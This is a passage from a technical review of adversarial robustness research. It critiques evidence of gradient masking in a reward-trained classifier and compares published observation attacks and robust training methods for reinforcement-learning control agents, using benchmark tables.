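The results show several of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. Transferred images do more damage than a white-box attack. Raising the Euclidean budget from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the reward-trained network's accuracy under PGD only from 71.2% to 69.1%. The main experiments used a budget of 7.0, fourteen times the 0.5 that is usual for CIFAR-10. Spread evenly over an image, that changes every value by about 32/255, yet the attack fails on 56% of the images. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports a similar result for Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence whose accuracy under PGD did not reach zero even with no limit on the perturbation.

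An appendix contains stronger evidence, because Zou and colleagues also ran PGD with $\ell_\infty$ budgets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an $\ell_\infty$ change of $\epsilon$ has a Euclidean length of at most $\epsilon\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.74 for 8/255. Every image within that $\ell_\infty$ budget is therefore also within a Euclidean budget of 2.0, and a Euclidean attack at 2.0 should do at least as much damage. The table compares such pairs for the reward-trained network:

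| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Greatest Euclidean length | Accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ PGD | Larger Euclidean budget | Accuracy, Euclidean PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 71.9% | 0.5 | 71.2% |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 49.3% | 1.0 | 70.1% |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 15.8% | 2.0 | 69.1% |
| 16/255 | 3.48 | 4.2% | 3.5 | 65.5% |

The last row shows that the network's true accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 3.5 is at most 4.2%. Its accuracy under Euclidean PGD was 65.5%, so the attack failed to find an existing harmful perturbation for at least 61% of the test images. The overlap between the budgets rules out Zou and colleagues' interpretation of the gap between the norms as a defence that works against Euclidean attacks but not $\ell_\infty$ ones.

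The Euclidean attack used by Zou and colleagues seems weak even against ordinary networks. At a budget of 7.0, an ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and adversarial training lowered this to 28.5%. A version pretrained on other images kept 67.6%, more than the 65.1% of its reward-trained counterpart. They attribute the high scores to the ResNet's residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it. But a ResNet-50 has these connections too, and *Robustness (Python Library)* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) lists an ordinary one that keeps only 0.13% accuracy on ImageNet at a budget of 3.0. Zou and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 kept 45.0% at 7.0 on ImageNet-100, which is easier because it has fewer classes, but hardly by enough to explain the difference.

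Zou and colleagues acknowledge that reward training makes adversarial images harder to find but doesn't remove them. They still see a practical benefit, since many testers use PGD by default. But an attacker with the training data can instead train an ordinary six-layer network in 20 minutes and use adversarial images made against it, which reduce the reward-trained network to 8.3% accuracy.

### The advantage with adversarial training

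Reward training's advantage holds up under AutoAttack only in networks that also had adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the reward-trained network keeps 35.4% accuracy under targeted APGD, and the label-trained network keeps 21.8%. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to two complementary defences, with adversarial training moving the decision boundary away from the images and reward training hiding the gradient.

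The AutoAttack budget was 7.0 on both CIFAR datasets and 3.5 on ImageNet-100, with no norm stated. For CIFAR-10 it was probably 7/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, because the APGD-CE results for all four networks are within about two points of those for $\ell_\infty$ PGD at 8/255. That would be a reasonable test, and reward training gives higher accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack. However, there is still gradient masking, because images made on the adversarially trained label network reduce the reward network's accuracy to 22.6%, while PGD images made on the reward network itself leave it at 46.9%.

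Both adversarially trained networks learned from one-step FGSM images with a budget of only 3/255. At 2/255, within that budget, their accuracy is nearly the same, at 77.6% for the label-trained network and 77.8% for the reward-trained one. The reward-trained network leads by 6 points at 4/255 and by 13 at 8/255, so its advantage appears only against attacks stronger than those it trained on. The label-trained network is also a weak baseline. Its accuracy under PGD at 8/255 is 25.1%, while Mądry's larger, PGD-trained network kept 47% at about the same budget when Athalye and colleagues tested it.

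The training also differed in other ways. Reward training ran for twenty times as many epochs. Both methods used the TRADES loss, with its weight $\beta$ on stability rising from 1 to 6, but the same $\beta$ may have a different effect in each. When the network is confidently right, the reward update from the clean image is only 0.55 times as strong as the cross-entropy update. If the stability term keeps its usual size, a $\beta$ of 6 acts like a $\beta$ of about 11. Reward training may simply have traded more clean accuracy for robustness.

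The other datasets fit that explanation. On CIFAR-100, the reward-trained network is 1.4 points more accurate than the label-trained one under targeted APGD, but it is less accurate under APGD-CE and 6.8 points less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet-100, it gains 1.4 points under attack but loses 12 points on clean images. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset that shows a large gain with little loss of clean accuracy, and the two networks differ by 0.7 points on clean images there in the AutoAttack test. The label-trained network's clean accuracy is 87.0% in that test but 90.1% in the PGD test, so the two tests apparently used different trained networks.

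### The 2020 precursor

Gupta (2020), in *Reinforcement Based Learning on Classification Task Could Yield Better Generalization*, found much the same pattern on CIFAR-10. Gupta gave a reward of +1 for a correct guess and −1 for a wrong one, on the theory that people learn from both kinds of feedback. If $p$ is the probability of a correct guess, the average reward is $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. The average update is therefore twice as large as with a 0/1 reward but has the same direction, though the penalties do change the noise in the updates.

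Without adversarial training, the reward-trained network did better under FGSM, but AutoAttack broke it easily. Gupta then trained small networks on FGSM images with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with AutoAttack at the same budget:

| Training | Epochs | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 220 | 52.9% | 30.4% |
| Labels | 60 | 51.0% | 26.4% |
| Labels | 220 | 59.1% | 18.0% |

Here the test and training budgets are the same, and their size is clear. The label-trained network became less robust with more training, so training it for as long as the reward-trained one would not have closed the gap. A label-trained network that learned from five-step PGD images reached 27.8%, 2.7 points below the reward-trained network.

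That margin is small for a single comparison. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* found that minor differences in training settings can change robust accuracy by 5%. Gupta also chose each network's training epoch by its performance on the test images. The networks classified barely half of the clean images correctly. The experiment supports the idea that reward training slows overfitting to FGSM images, but it does not show that the benefit would remain in a larger, better-trained network.

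### What a fair test would need

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 2026 study by December 2026. A convincing one would have to change both the training and the attacks:

- Both networks would learn from multi-step attacks at the budget used for testing. Each would have its own tuned learning rate and $\beta$, with the best epoch chosen on separate validation images.
- The comparison would be at equal clean accuracy, over several training runs, and would include a ResNet. Zou and colleagues report AutoAttack results only for the six-layer network.
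- The attacks would include AutoAttack with a stated norm and budget, images transferred from label-trained networks, and PGD with several step sizes and restarts. An image would count as a failure if any of them succeeded.
- The budget would rise until accuracy reached zero, as *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends.

AutoAttack alone would not be enough to evaluate a method already known to mask gradients. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) documents extreme masking in a network with a denoising front end, even though it is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, features researchers don't usually associate with masking.

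Further controls could separate the two things that reward training changes. Cross-entropy with each image weighted by $0.05 + 0.5p$ would reproduce the average reward update without the noise. Conversely, one could add similar noise to ordinary cross-entropy. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers a way to vary the weighting gradually. It expands the logarithm as

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

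and keeps the first $T$ terms. One term gives reward training, and adding more moves the objective towards cross-entropy. If the weighting causes the extra robustness, it should fade as $T$ grows. If it persists, the noise or the longer training is the more likely cause.

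## Which attacks are used to test reinforcement-learning agents?

An agent acts repeatedly, so a false observation may do little harm at first but a great deal later. A classifier makes one decision at a time, even when it is trained by reward.

### Why the worst single error may not be the worst attack

Suppose an agent walks along a path for ten steps and earns 5 points per step, or 50 in all. At the first step it reaches a junction, where an attacker can falsify its observation and cause any one of three mistakes:

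| Mistake | Reward at that step | Return if the attack then stops | Return if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stumble, then carry on | 1 | 46 | 46 |
| Enter a dead end | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Take a narrow ledge | 5 | 50 | −95 |

An agent that observes correctly does as well on the ledge as on the path. But a second false observation makes the agent fall off the ledge, which loses 100 points and ends the walk. The attacker can't fool the agent anywhere else.

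An attacker who considers only the agent's next reward picks the attack that lowers that reward most. One who knows how much each action is worth to an undisturbed agent pushes the agent toward the action with the lowest long-term value. One who plans its own later attacks can lead the agent into a state that would be safe if the attacks stopped, but where another attack does serious harm. Much of the progress in attacks has been a move from the first kind of attacker to the last.

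### The state-adversarial decision process

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalized this problem as the state-adversarial decision process, which adds a set $B(s)$ of allowed false observations to the Markov decision process, the usual model of an agent's task. In most tests, $B(s)$ contains every observation within an $\ell_\infty$ distance $\epsilon$ of the true one. Tests with altered physics or a hostile opponent fall outside this model because they change the state itself.

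For a fixed policy $\pi$, let $\tilde V(s)$ be the lowest expected return that any such attacker can force from state $s$. It satisfies

$$\tilde V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma \tilde V(s')\big].$$

The agent chooses its action $a$ from the false observation $\hat s$, but the next state $s'$ and the reward $R$ depend on the true state $s$. Because $\tilde V$ also appears on the right-hand side, the attacker takes its later attacks into account at every step. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying the right-hand side repeatedly, from any starting guess, converges to $\tilde V$.

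This calculation is practical only for small problems. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) solved it for an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target while avoiding traps. Shifting the agent's observed position by one cell was enough to make it walk into a trap repeatedly. The agent's policy was a simple table rather than a neural network, which shows that an agent can be fragile because of what its policy does, even if it reads its observations perfectly.

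The 2020 paper also limits how much an attack can cost. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* corrects the constant in that result and gives

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\text{wc}}) \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\text{TV}}\big].$$

The left side is the expected return lost to the strongest attacker, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. $D_{\text{TV}}$ measures how much the attack changes the agent's action probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the formula averages it over the states the agent visits. If $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction equals $20{,}000\,R_{\max}$, but no two returns can differ by more than $200\,R_{\max}$. The limit is therefore informative only if the average $D_{\text{TV}}$ is below 0.01. It shows that an agent loses little return if the attack barely changes its action probabilities, but it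 doesn't show that a large change causes a large loss.

### Attacks that treat each step separately

The earliest attacks came directly from image classification. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) credits Sandy Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration, in 2017, which used the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) against agents trained with three different algorithms. The attack treats the agent's preferred action as the correct label and alters the observation to make that action less likely.

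PGD is often enough against ordinary agents that play from images. Zhang and colleagues ran ten-step PGD with a budget of 1/255 on agents trained with DQN, an algorithm that estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. The agent's score fell from 21 to −21 in the video game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, and from 34 to 0 in Freeway. Stronger attacks are needed mainly for smaller budgets, for agents that observe a few measurements instead of an image, and for agents trained to resist attacks.

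Other early attacks perturbed only some time steps. Zhang and colleagues describe one from 2017, by Lin and colleagues, that used a generative model to plan how to lure the agent to a chosen state. Such attacks limit both the size of each perturbation and the number of steps attacked.

An attack that makes the best action less likely may still leave the agent with a good one. A 2018 attack by Pattanaik and colleagues therefore uses a critic, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$. The attack searches for the false observation $\hat s$ that leads the agent to the action with the lowest estimated return in the true state, $Q(s, \pi(\hat s))$. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the original version used $Q(\hat s, \pi(\hat s))$, which scores the action in the false state. Using the true state made the attack more successful.

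Many agents have no such critic. PPO, a common training algorithm, learns only $V(s)$, the value of being in a state. An attacker can search for an observation with a low $V(\hat s)$, but an observation that looks bad need not lead to a bad action. Zhang and colleagues tried this attack on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot rewarded for walking forward. The average return was 4,620 without the attack and 4,589 with it.

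They proposed two attacks that do not depend on the agent's critic. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack looks for the observation that most changes the agent's action. If the policy draws actions from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the attack maximises

$$\big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(s)-\mu(\hat s)\big).$$

Dividing by $\Sigma$ measures each change against the action's normal variation. A shift of 0.2 in a motor command counts 25 times as much when the command usually varies by 0.1 as when it varies by 0.5. The gradient is zero at the true observation, as in the TRADES attack, so the search adds random noise to get started.

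Robust SARSA instead trains a new critic by watching the agent act. From records of a state, an action, the reward $r$, the next state $s'$ and the next action $a'$, it minimises

$$\sum_i \big[r_i + \gamma Q(s'_i,a'_i) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 + \lambda \sum_i \max_{\hat a \in B(a_i)} \big[Q(s_i,\hat a) - Q(s_i,a_i)\big]^2 .$$

The first sum trains the critic to value an action at its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the critic if its estimate jumps when the action changes slightly. Gradients from a critic with such jumps would mislead the attack, much as gradient masking does in a classifier. The attack then uses the trained critic to guide its search for a false observation.

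The same Walker2d agent earned a return of 4,469 under MAD and 914 under Robust SARSA. But Robust SARSA's new critic still estimates the return the agent would get if it continued undisturbed. In the junction example, the critic would therefore rate the ledge as highly as the path, and the attack would choose the dead end.

### Adversaries that learn

An attacker can learn to plan by trial and error. If the agent's policy stays fixed, the agent and its environment together form an ordinary decision process for the attacker, whose action is to choose a false observation. The 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues turns this into an attack that later work calls SA-RL:

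1. The adversary, a neural network, receives the true state $s$ and outputs a perturbation $\Delta$.
2. The program projects $s + \Delta$ back into $B(s)$ if it exceeds the budget.
3. The agent acts on the result, and the environment moves on.
4. The adversary receives the agent's reward with the sign reversed.

A standard algorithm such as PPO trains the adversary over many episodes. This requires running the agent but not seeing its gradients. On the simulated robots HalfCheetah and Ant, the Robust SARSA attack made the agent stall with a small positive return, while the SA-RL attack made it run backwards with a large negative return.

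The adversary must choose a value for every number in the observation, which is difficult when the observation is an image containing thousands of them. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) splits this task between two components in an attack called PA-AD. A "director", trained by reinforcement learning, decides how the agent's action should change. An "actor", which needs no training, uses the agent's gradients to find a false observation $\hat s$ that causes the change. If the actions are continuous, such as motor forces, the director outputs a target action $\hat a$ and the actor minimises $\lVert \pi(\hat s) - \hat a \rVert$ within the budget. In a game, the director only has to pick one of the available moves, of which there may be 18.

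Sun and colleagues prove that the attack is the strongest possible if the director is optimal and the actor solves its part exactly. Neither condition holds in practice, but dividing the work between them still helps greatly with images. At a budget of 0.0002 on pixel values between 0 and 1, a DQN agent playing Pong scored 20 under SA-RL, −10 under Huang's attack on the preferred action and −21 under PA-AD. That budget is about a twentieth of the smallest change an 8-bit image can record, so a real attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the program had loaded the image.

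The next table gives average returns for ordinary PPO agents controlling four simulated robots. The budget applies to normalised observations.

| Robot | Numbers observed | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
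| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

PA-AD's advantage over SA-RL is largest for Ant, which has the largest observation. SA-RL does better on HalfCheetah, though by less than the variation between episodes. The difference between the attacks matters even more for agents trained to resist them. One such Ant agent had a return of 2,511 under SA-RL but −1,296 under PA-AD.

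### The same attacker settings don't work on every agent

AutoAttack made tests of classifiers more reliable by removing settings that the tester had to choose. Attacks that learn bring back choices like the learning rate, and an adversary trained with an unsuitable rate may never learn to do harm. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) examined how much these choices matter.

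One study trained agents with six defences and tested each defence against 432 versions of the PA-AD attack, which differed in learning rates and other training settings. It then listed the strongest 5% of versions against each defence, about 22, and compared the lists using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of versions that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. Two lists of 22 with 4 in common would score 4/40, or 0.1. The similarities were low, so settings tuned against one defence were often poor against another. A new defence can therefore appear robust because the tester reused settings that worked on an old one.

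Their remedy is to try a large grid of settings on every agent, with three random seeds for each:

| Attack | Settings | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 432 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 600 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 1,296 |
| Total | 776 | 2,328 |

Earlier work used far fewer attackers and often did not report which settings it had tried.

The larger search also changes the usual ranking of attacks by strength. Across 18 comparisons (six defences in three environments), Robust SARSA produced the lowest return in 10, SA-RL in 7 and PA-AD in 1, although PA-AD had the most attackers. Some margins are negligible, but for one Walker2d agent the lowest return was 1,624 under Robust SARSA, 3,736 under PA-AD and 4,701 under SA-RL. Andam and colleagues describe PA-AD's search for a perturbation as a single FGSM step, so a more careful search might make it stronger. Even so, a test that used only the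 theoretically optimal attacks would have overestimated the robustness of most of these agents.

Testing the six defences took about 8,292 processor-hours per environment, or nearly a year on a single processor core, excluding the time spent tuning the defences. Random search might need less computation, so Andam and colleagues tried it for Robust SARSA against one defence, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None of the searches found a stronger attack than the full grid, though larger ones came closer. This supports using the grid as a final test, but doesn't show whether random search would be enough for the other attacks.

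### Why the average return can mislead

A tester with thousands of results for one agent must decide how to combine them. These invented returns for two agents, each facing the same five attackers, show why the choice matters:

| Agent | Returns under five attackers | Mean | Median | Mean of worst two | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000, 4,900, 4,800, 4,700, 100 | 3,900 | 4,800 | 2,400 | 100 |
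| B | 3,700, 3,600, 3,500, 3,400, 3,300 | 3,500 | 3,500 | 3,350 | 3,300 |

Agent A has the higher mean and median, but one attacker makes it fail almost completely. A real attacker could try many settings and use the most damaging one, so agent B is the safer choice. Andam and colleagues found the same pattern among five trained agents, where an agent with catastrophic failures ranked first by both mean and median.

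They therefore report the minimum and the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average return over the worst few percent of attackers. In the table, the mean of the worst two is the CVaR at 40%. With 2,328 attackers, the CVaR at 1% averages about 23 results, so it depends less on a single lucky attacker than the minimum does. The choice of percentage can change how defences rank. In Walker2d, one defence did better than another on the worst 2% of attackers but worse on larger percentages.

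Adding many harmless attackers improves an agent's CVaR but not its minimum, because the worst 1% then includes more of the moderately harmful attackers. CVaR is therefore comparable only between agents that faced the same attackers. Both measures can also miss rare disasters within an attacker's run, because Andam and colleagues summarise each attacker's 1,000 episodes by the interquartile mean, which drops the worst and best quarters of episodes.

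### Two shared libraries

Researchers who test reinforcement-learning agents have had no equivalent of RobustBench. Most groups have written their own attacks or built on older code, and reusing code can spread mistakes. Andam and colleagues found that the published code for one 2020 defence wrongly scaled the random noise in its inner search. Early in training, the noise was so small that the search barely moved away from the true observation, where the gradient is zero. Most later code inherited the error. For two other defences, the published code did not match the method described in the paper.

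The advrl library reimplements six defences and all the main attacks on observations, from random noise to PA-AD, with each method in its own file. It stores the settings, random seeds and return of every episode so others can repeat a test.

In June 2026, Mohan and colleagues released RoAd-RL, which lets a tester combine any agent, attack and defence. The defences are filters that alter the observation before it reaches the agent. They tested 192 combinations on a moon-landing task and a highway-driving task, over 115,200 episodes. The score is the agent's return averaged over attack budgets from 0 to 0.05, divided by its unattacked return, so 1 means no loss of return.

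On the landing task, an agent trained with SAC, an algorithm for continuous actions, scored 0.59 under PGD. Averaging its last three observations raised this to 0.75. Other filters lowered scores more than the attacks did. A DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM with no filter and −2.02 with a filter meant to detect adversarial observations. Averaging was also unreliable, since it cut the SAC driving agent's score from 1.00 to about 0.54.

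RoAd-RL is useful for exposing harmful filters, but it is a weak test of robustness because it has no learned adversary and its attacks don't account for the filter. PGD was also weaker than FGSM against the DQN landing agent, which is one of the warning signs from tests of classifiers. A likely reason is that its PGD takes ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so it uses the full budget only if every step points the same way. The PPO driving agent scored exactly 1.000 in every combination. That would happen if the agent always took the same action, so the score may not be evidence of robustness.

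### Agents with a learned world model

Some agents also learn to predict how their environment will change. Dreamer, a well-known example, compresses each image into an internal state, combines it with a memory of earlier steps, and trains its policy partly on imagined futures. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, attacked Dreamer and three variants on 20 tasks, half of them with a simulated robot arm. The attacker perturbs only the camera image but can aim at different parts of the agent. The table shows how often each aim was the most damaging across the 80 pairs of agent and task:

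| Aim of the attack | Most damaging in |
|---|---|
| Lower the critic's estimate of the state's value | 32 |
| Make the choice of action more random | 28 |
| Change the distribution of actions, as MAD does | 12 |
| Push the internal state away from its normal value | 4 |
| Make the internal state disagree with the model's own prediction | 4 |

Only the last two attacks exploit the world model, and one or the other was the strongest in a tenth of the cases. Both did far more damage than random noise, but these results give little reason to think that the world model is the weakest part of the agent.

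The first aim's success is surprising because the similar attack on $V(\hat s)$ barely affected the PPO agent in Walker2d, and Dreamer's critic guides training but does not choose actions when the agent runs. However, the critic and the policy take the same internal state as input, so a perturbation that causes errors in one probably causes errors in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the timing of the attacks on four tasks. The attack makes the internal state disagree with the model's prediction. The scores are averages over the four agents, again for a range of budgets, and a score of 1 is the highest possible return.

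| Images attacked | Attack | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| First half of the episode | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Every second image | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Every fourth image | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Every sixth image | 0.95 | 0.96 |

Early attacks do more harm than late ones that alter the same number of images. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that persist in the agent's memory, but an early mistake also leaves the robot in a worse position, which would harm an agent without memory too. The sparse attacks are better evidence about memory, because three correct images out of four are enough to remove nearly all the damage.

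All these attacks optimise each image separately, with FGSM or with the same short-step PGD as RoAd-RL, and none learns to plan across an episode. The benchmark therefore probably underestimates what a determined attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues cite another project, WMAttack, where an automated search over attack settings produced stronger attacks on such agents than hand-picked settings did.

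## How do robustly trained agents compare with one another and with ordinary agents?

Robust training prevents complete failure in some agents, but how much it helps depends heavily on the task and on details of the training. An ordinary agent controlling the simulated robot HalfCheetah earns a return of 5,917 without an attack and −128 under attack, while several robustly trained agents still earn more than 3,000 under attack. On Walker2d, some robustly trained agents do no better under attack than ordinary ones.

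The methods fall into two families. Regularisers add a term to the usual training loss and need no attacker. The other family trains the agent in episodes where a learned adversary falsifies its observations. Most comparisons use PPO as the base algorithm. PPO runs the current policy for a while and estimates each action's advantage $A_t$, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's average action in that state. It then minimises

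$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t, 1 \pm c)\,A_t\big)\big], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)} .$$

The ratio $r_t$ compares the action's probability under the new and old policies, so the update makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely. Clipping removes any benefit from changing the ratio by more than $c$ in one round.

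### Four regularisers

SA-Reg, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, penalises the largest change in the policy that an attacker could cause:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \kappa\, \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big)\Big].$$

This penalty is the counterpart of the stability term in TRADES. Suppose the policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and CROWN or interval bounds guarantee that no allowed perturbation moves the mean below 0.3 or above 0.6. The penalty is then at most $\tfrac12(0.2/0.1)^2 = 2$. A noisy gradient search can replace the bounds, which may overestimate the worst-case penalty, but the search may underestimate it. Andam and colleagues found that ten search steps gave far smaller values than the bounds did.

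SA-Reg treats all states alike, although a small change of action matters more at the edge of a cliff than on open ground. RADIAL, a 2021 method by Oikarinen and colleagues, takes rewards into account. It computes PPO's loss a second time with a pessimistic ratio, using the lowest probability that the bounds allow for an action with a positive advantage and the highest for one with a negative advantage. If the agent in the example tried the command 0.7 and it turned out well, RADIAL assumes that an attacker moves the mean to 0.3, which makes 0.7 about 400 times less likely. If it turned out badly, RADIAL assumes a mean of 0.6, which makes 0.7 4.5 times more likely. Because the advantages come from undisturbed episodes, the loss doesn't account for what an attacker might do later.

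Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, introduced WocaR-RL, which estimates the return that would remain if the attacks continued. It trains a second critic, $\underline{Q}$, towards the target

$$r + \gamma \min_{b \in M(s')} \underline{Q}(s', b),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state, and $M(s')$ contains every action that the bounds allow an attacker to induce there. In the earlier junction example, this critic would count the later fall from the ledge. It needs no attacked episodes, because it can learn from steps the agent has already taken.

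The policy then favours actions with high worst-case values as well as high advantages. WocaR-RL also includes an SA-Reg penalty to encourage stability, and weights it more heavily in states where the worst action would reduce the return more.

Advis, the method that Andam and colleagues propose, does without the second critic. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting episodes that the agent played undisturbed. The weight of episode $i$ is the product of RADIAL's pessimistic ratios over its steps:

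$$\hat J = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \rho_i R_i, \qquad \rho_i = \prod_k \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)} .$$

Suppose two episodes earned returns of 100 and 10, and an attack would halve the probability of the first and double that of the second. The estimated return under attack is then $(0.5 \times 100 + 2 \times 10)/2 = 35$, compared with a plain average of 55. One version of Advis raises this estimate directly, another shrinks the squared gap between the estimate and the ordinary return, and a third penalises the gap only when the estimate is lower.

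Such products are unstable over long episodes. A ratio of 0.99 at each of 1,000 steps gives 0.00004, while 1.01 gives about 21,000. Advis therefore works on short windows of an episode, can normalise the weights, and raises the budget gradually during training. It also inherits a weakness from RADIAL, which uses a different perturbation for each action and evaluates actions by their undisturbed advantages. The altered probabilities need not add up to one, so the estimate may not match any real attacker. Advis adds up the effects of many attacks over an episode, but it assumes an attacker that doesn't plan.

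### Training against a learned adversary

SA-ATLA and PA-ATLA use an attacker that does plan. They alternate between two steps:

1. Freeze the agent and train an adversary to lower its return.
2. Freeze the adversary and train the agent on the observations it falsifies.

SA-ATLA uses the SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA uses PA-AD. Both methods roughly double the interaction with the environment because the adversary needs its own episodes.

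An agent may also overfit to the adversaries it trained against. Liang and colleagues describe a PA-ATLA agent that learned to make the two-legged Walker2d hop on one leg, which they see as a possible sign of such overfitting. Their WocaR-RL agent learned to lower its body instead.

### The 2026 comparison

Andam and colleagues trained agents with all six methods for 2 million steps, using the same small network, and ran their 2,328 learned attackers against each. The table gives the return without attack, followed by the lowest return under any attacker.

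| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

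Advis has the highest worst-case return on all three robots, but on HalfCheetah it leads RADIAL by only 83 points. That lead is uncertain mainly because each method had only three training runs, and a new run might change the result. Returns also vary between episodes, with standard deviations of 729 and 533, but this variation mostly averages out because each attacker's score covers 1,000 episodes.

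The loss in clean return is clearest on Hopper, where Advis earns 955 less than SA-Reg without an attack but 441 more under the worst one. Advis also leads on HalfCheetah and Hopper when returns are averaged over the worst 1% to 10% of attackers instead of taken from the single worst. On Walker2d, Advis beats SA-Reg over the worst 2%, or about 47 attackers, but SA-Reg does better over larger shares. Advis is therefore the better choice there for someone who expects a determined attacker, while SA-Reg is reasonable for someone who expects a mixture of stronger and weaker ones.

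SA-Reg's Walker2d result is also unusually variable. Under Robust SARSA, its average return is 803 with a standard deviation of 1,691, which suggests that the robot falls early in many episodes and walks well in others.

Andam and colleagues designed Advis, the winning method, and chose each method's final settings using the same attackers that produced the reported scores. This makes all the scores somewhat optimistic, especially for methods with more settings to choose from. Advis had more settings than SA-Reg or RADIAL, including a choice of three losses, none of which was best on every robot. In a smaller test with A3C, another training algorithm, Advis again beat both methods, but its lead over SA-Reg on Hopper was only 4 points.

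### What an ordinary agent would have scored

Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, report results for an ordinary PPO agent under attack, which Andam and colleagues do not. The robots and budgets are the same in both papers. Nakanishi and colleagues also retrained four of the robust methods, using code from the original papers and mostly the original settings. The next table compares their worst-case returns with the 2026 ones.

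| Method | HalfCheetah, 2025 | 2026 | Hopper, 2025 | 2026 | Walker2d, 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | −128 | – | 871 | – | 540 | – |
| SA-Reg | 2,839 | 3,796 | 1,528 | 1,129 | 281 | 401 |
| SA-ATLA | 3,504 | 343 | 1,806 | 869 | 2,359 | 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,235 | 1,934 | 1,020 | 615 | 1,625 | 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 1,566 | −89 | 1,575 | 596 | 3,791 | 185 |

In the earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, ordinary agents fell to −660, 160 and 804 on these robots. Most of the robust methods score well above both baselines on HalfCheetah, but the 2026 WocaR-RL agent scores about the same as an ordinary one. On Walker2d, SA-Reg, SA-ATLA and WocaR-RL all scored below both baselines in 2026. These methods may not have made the agent worse, because the 2026 test used many more attackers, and an ordinary agent might also have scored lower under it.

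Nakanishi and colleagues also tested a fourth robot, Ant, on which ordinary PPO's score fell from 5,628 to −404. SA-Reg still scored 3,196, PA-ATLA 2,700 and SA-ATLA 2,408, while WocaR-RL fell to −637.

As with classifiers, whether this protection improves average reward depends on how often attacks occur. On HalfCheetah without attack, ordinary PPO scores 5,917 and the SA-ATLA agent scores 5,082. If an attacker uses the strongest attack in a fraction $q$ of episodes, the ordinary agent scores higher on average only when $q$ is below about 19%.

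### Why the two sets of results differ

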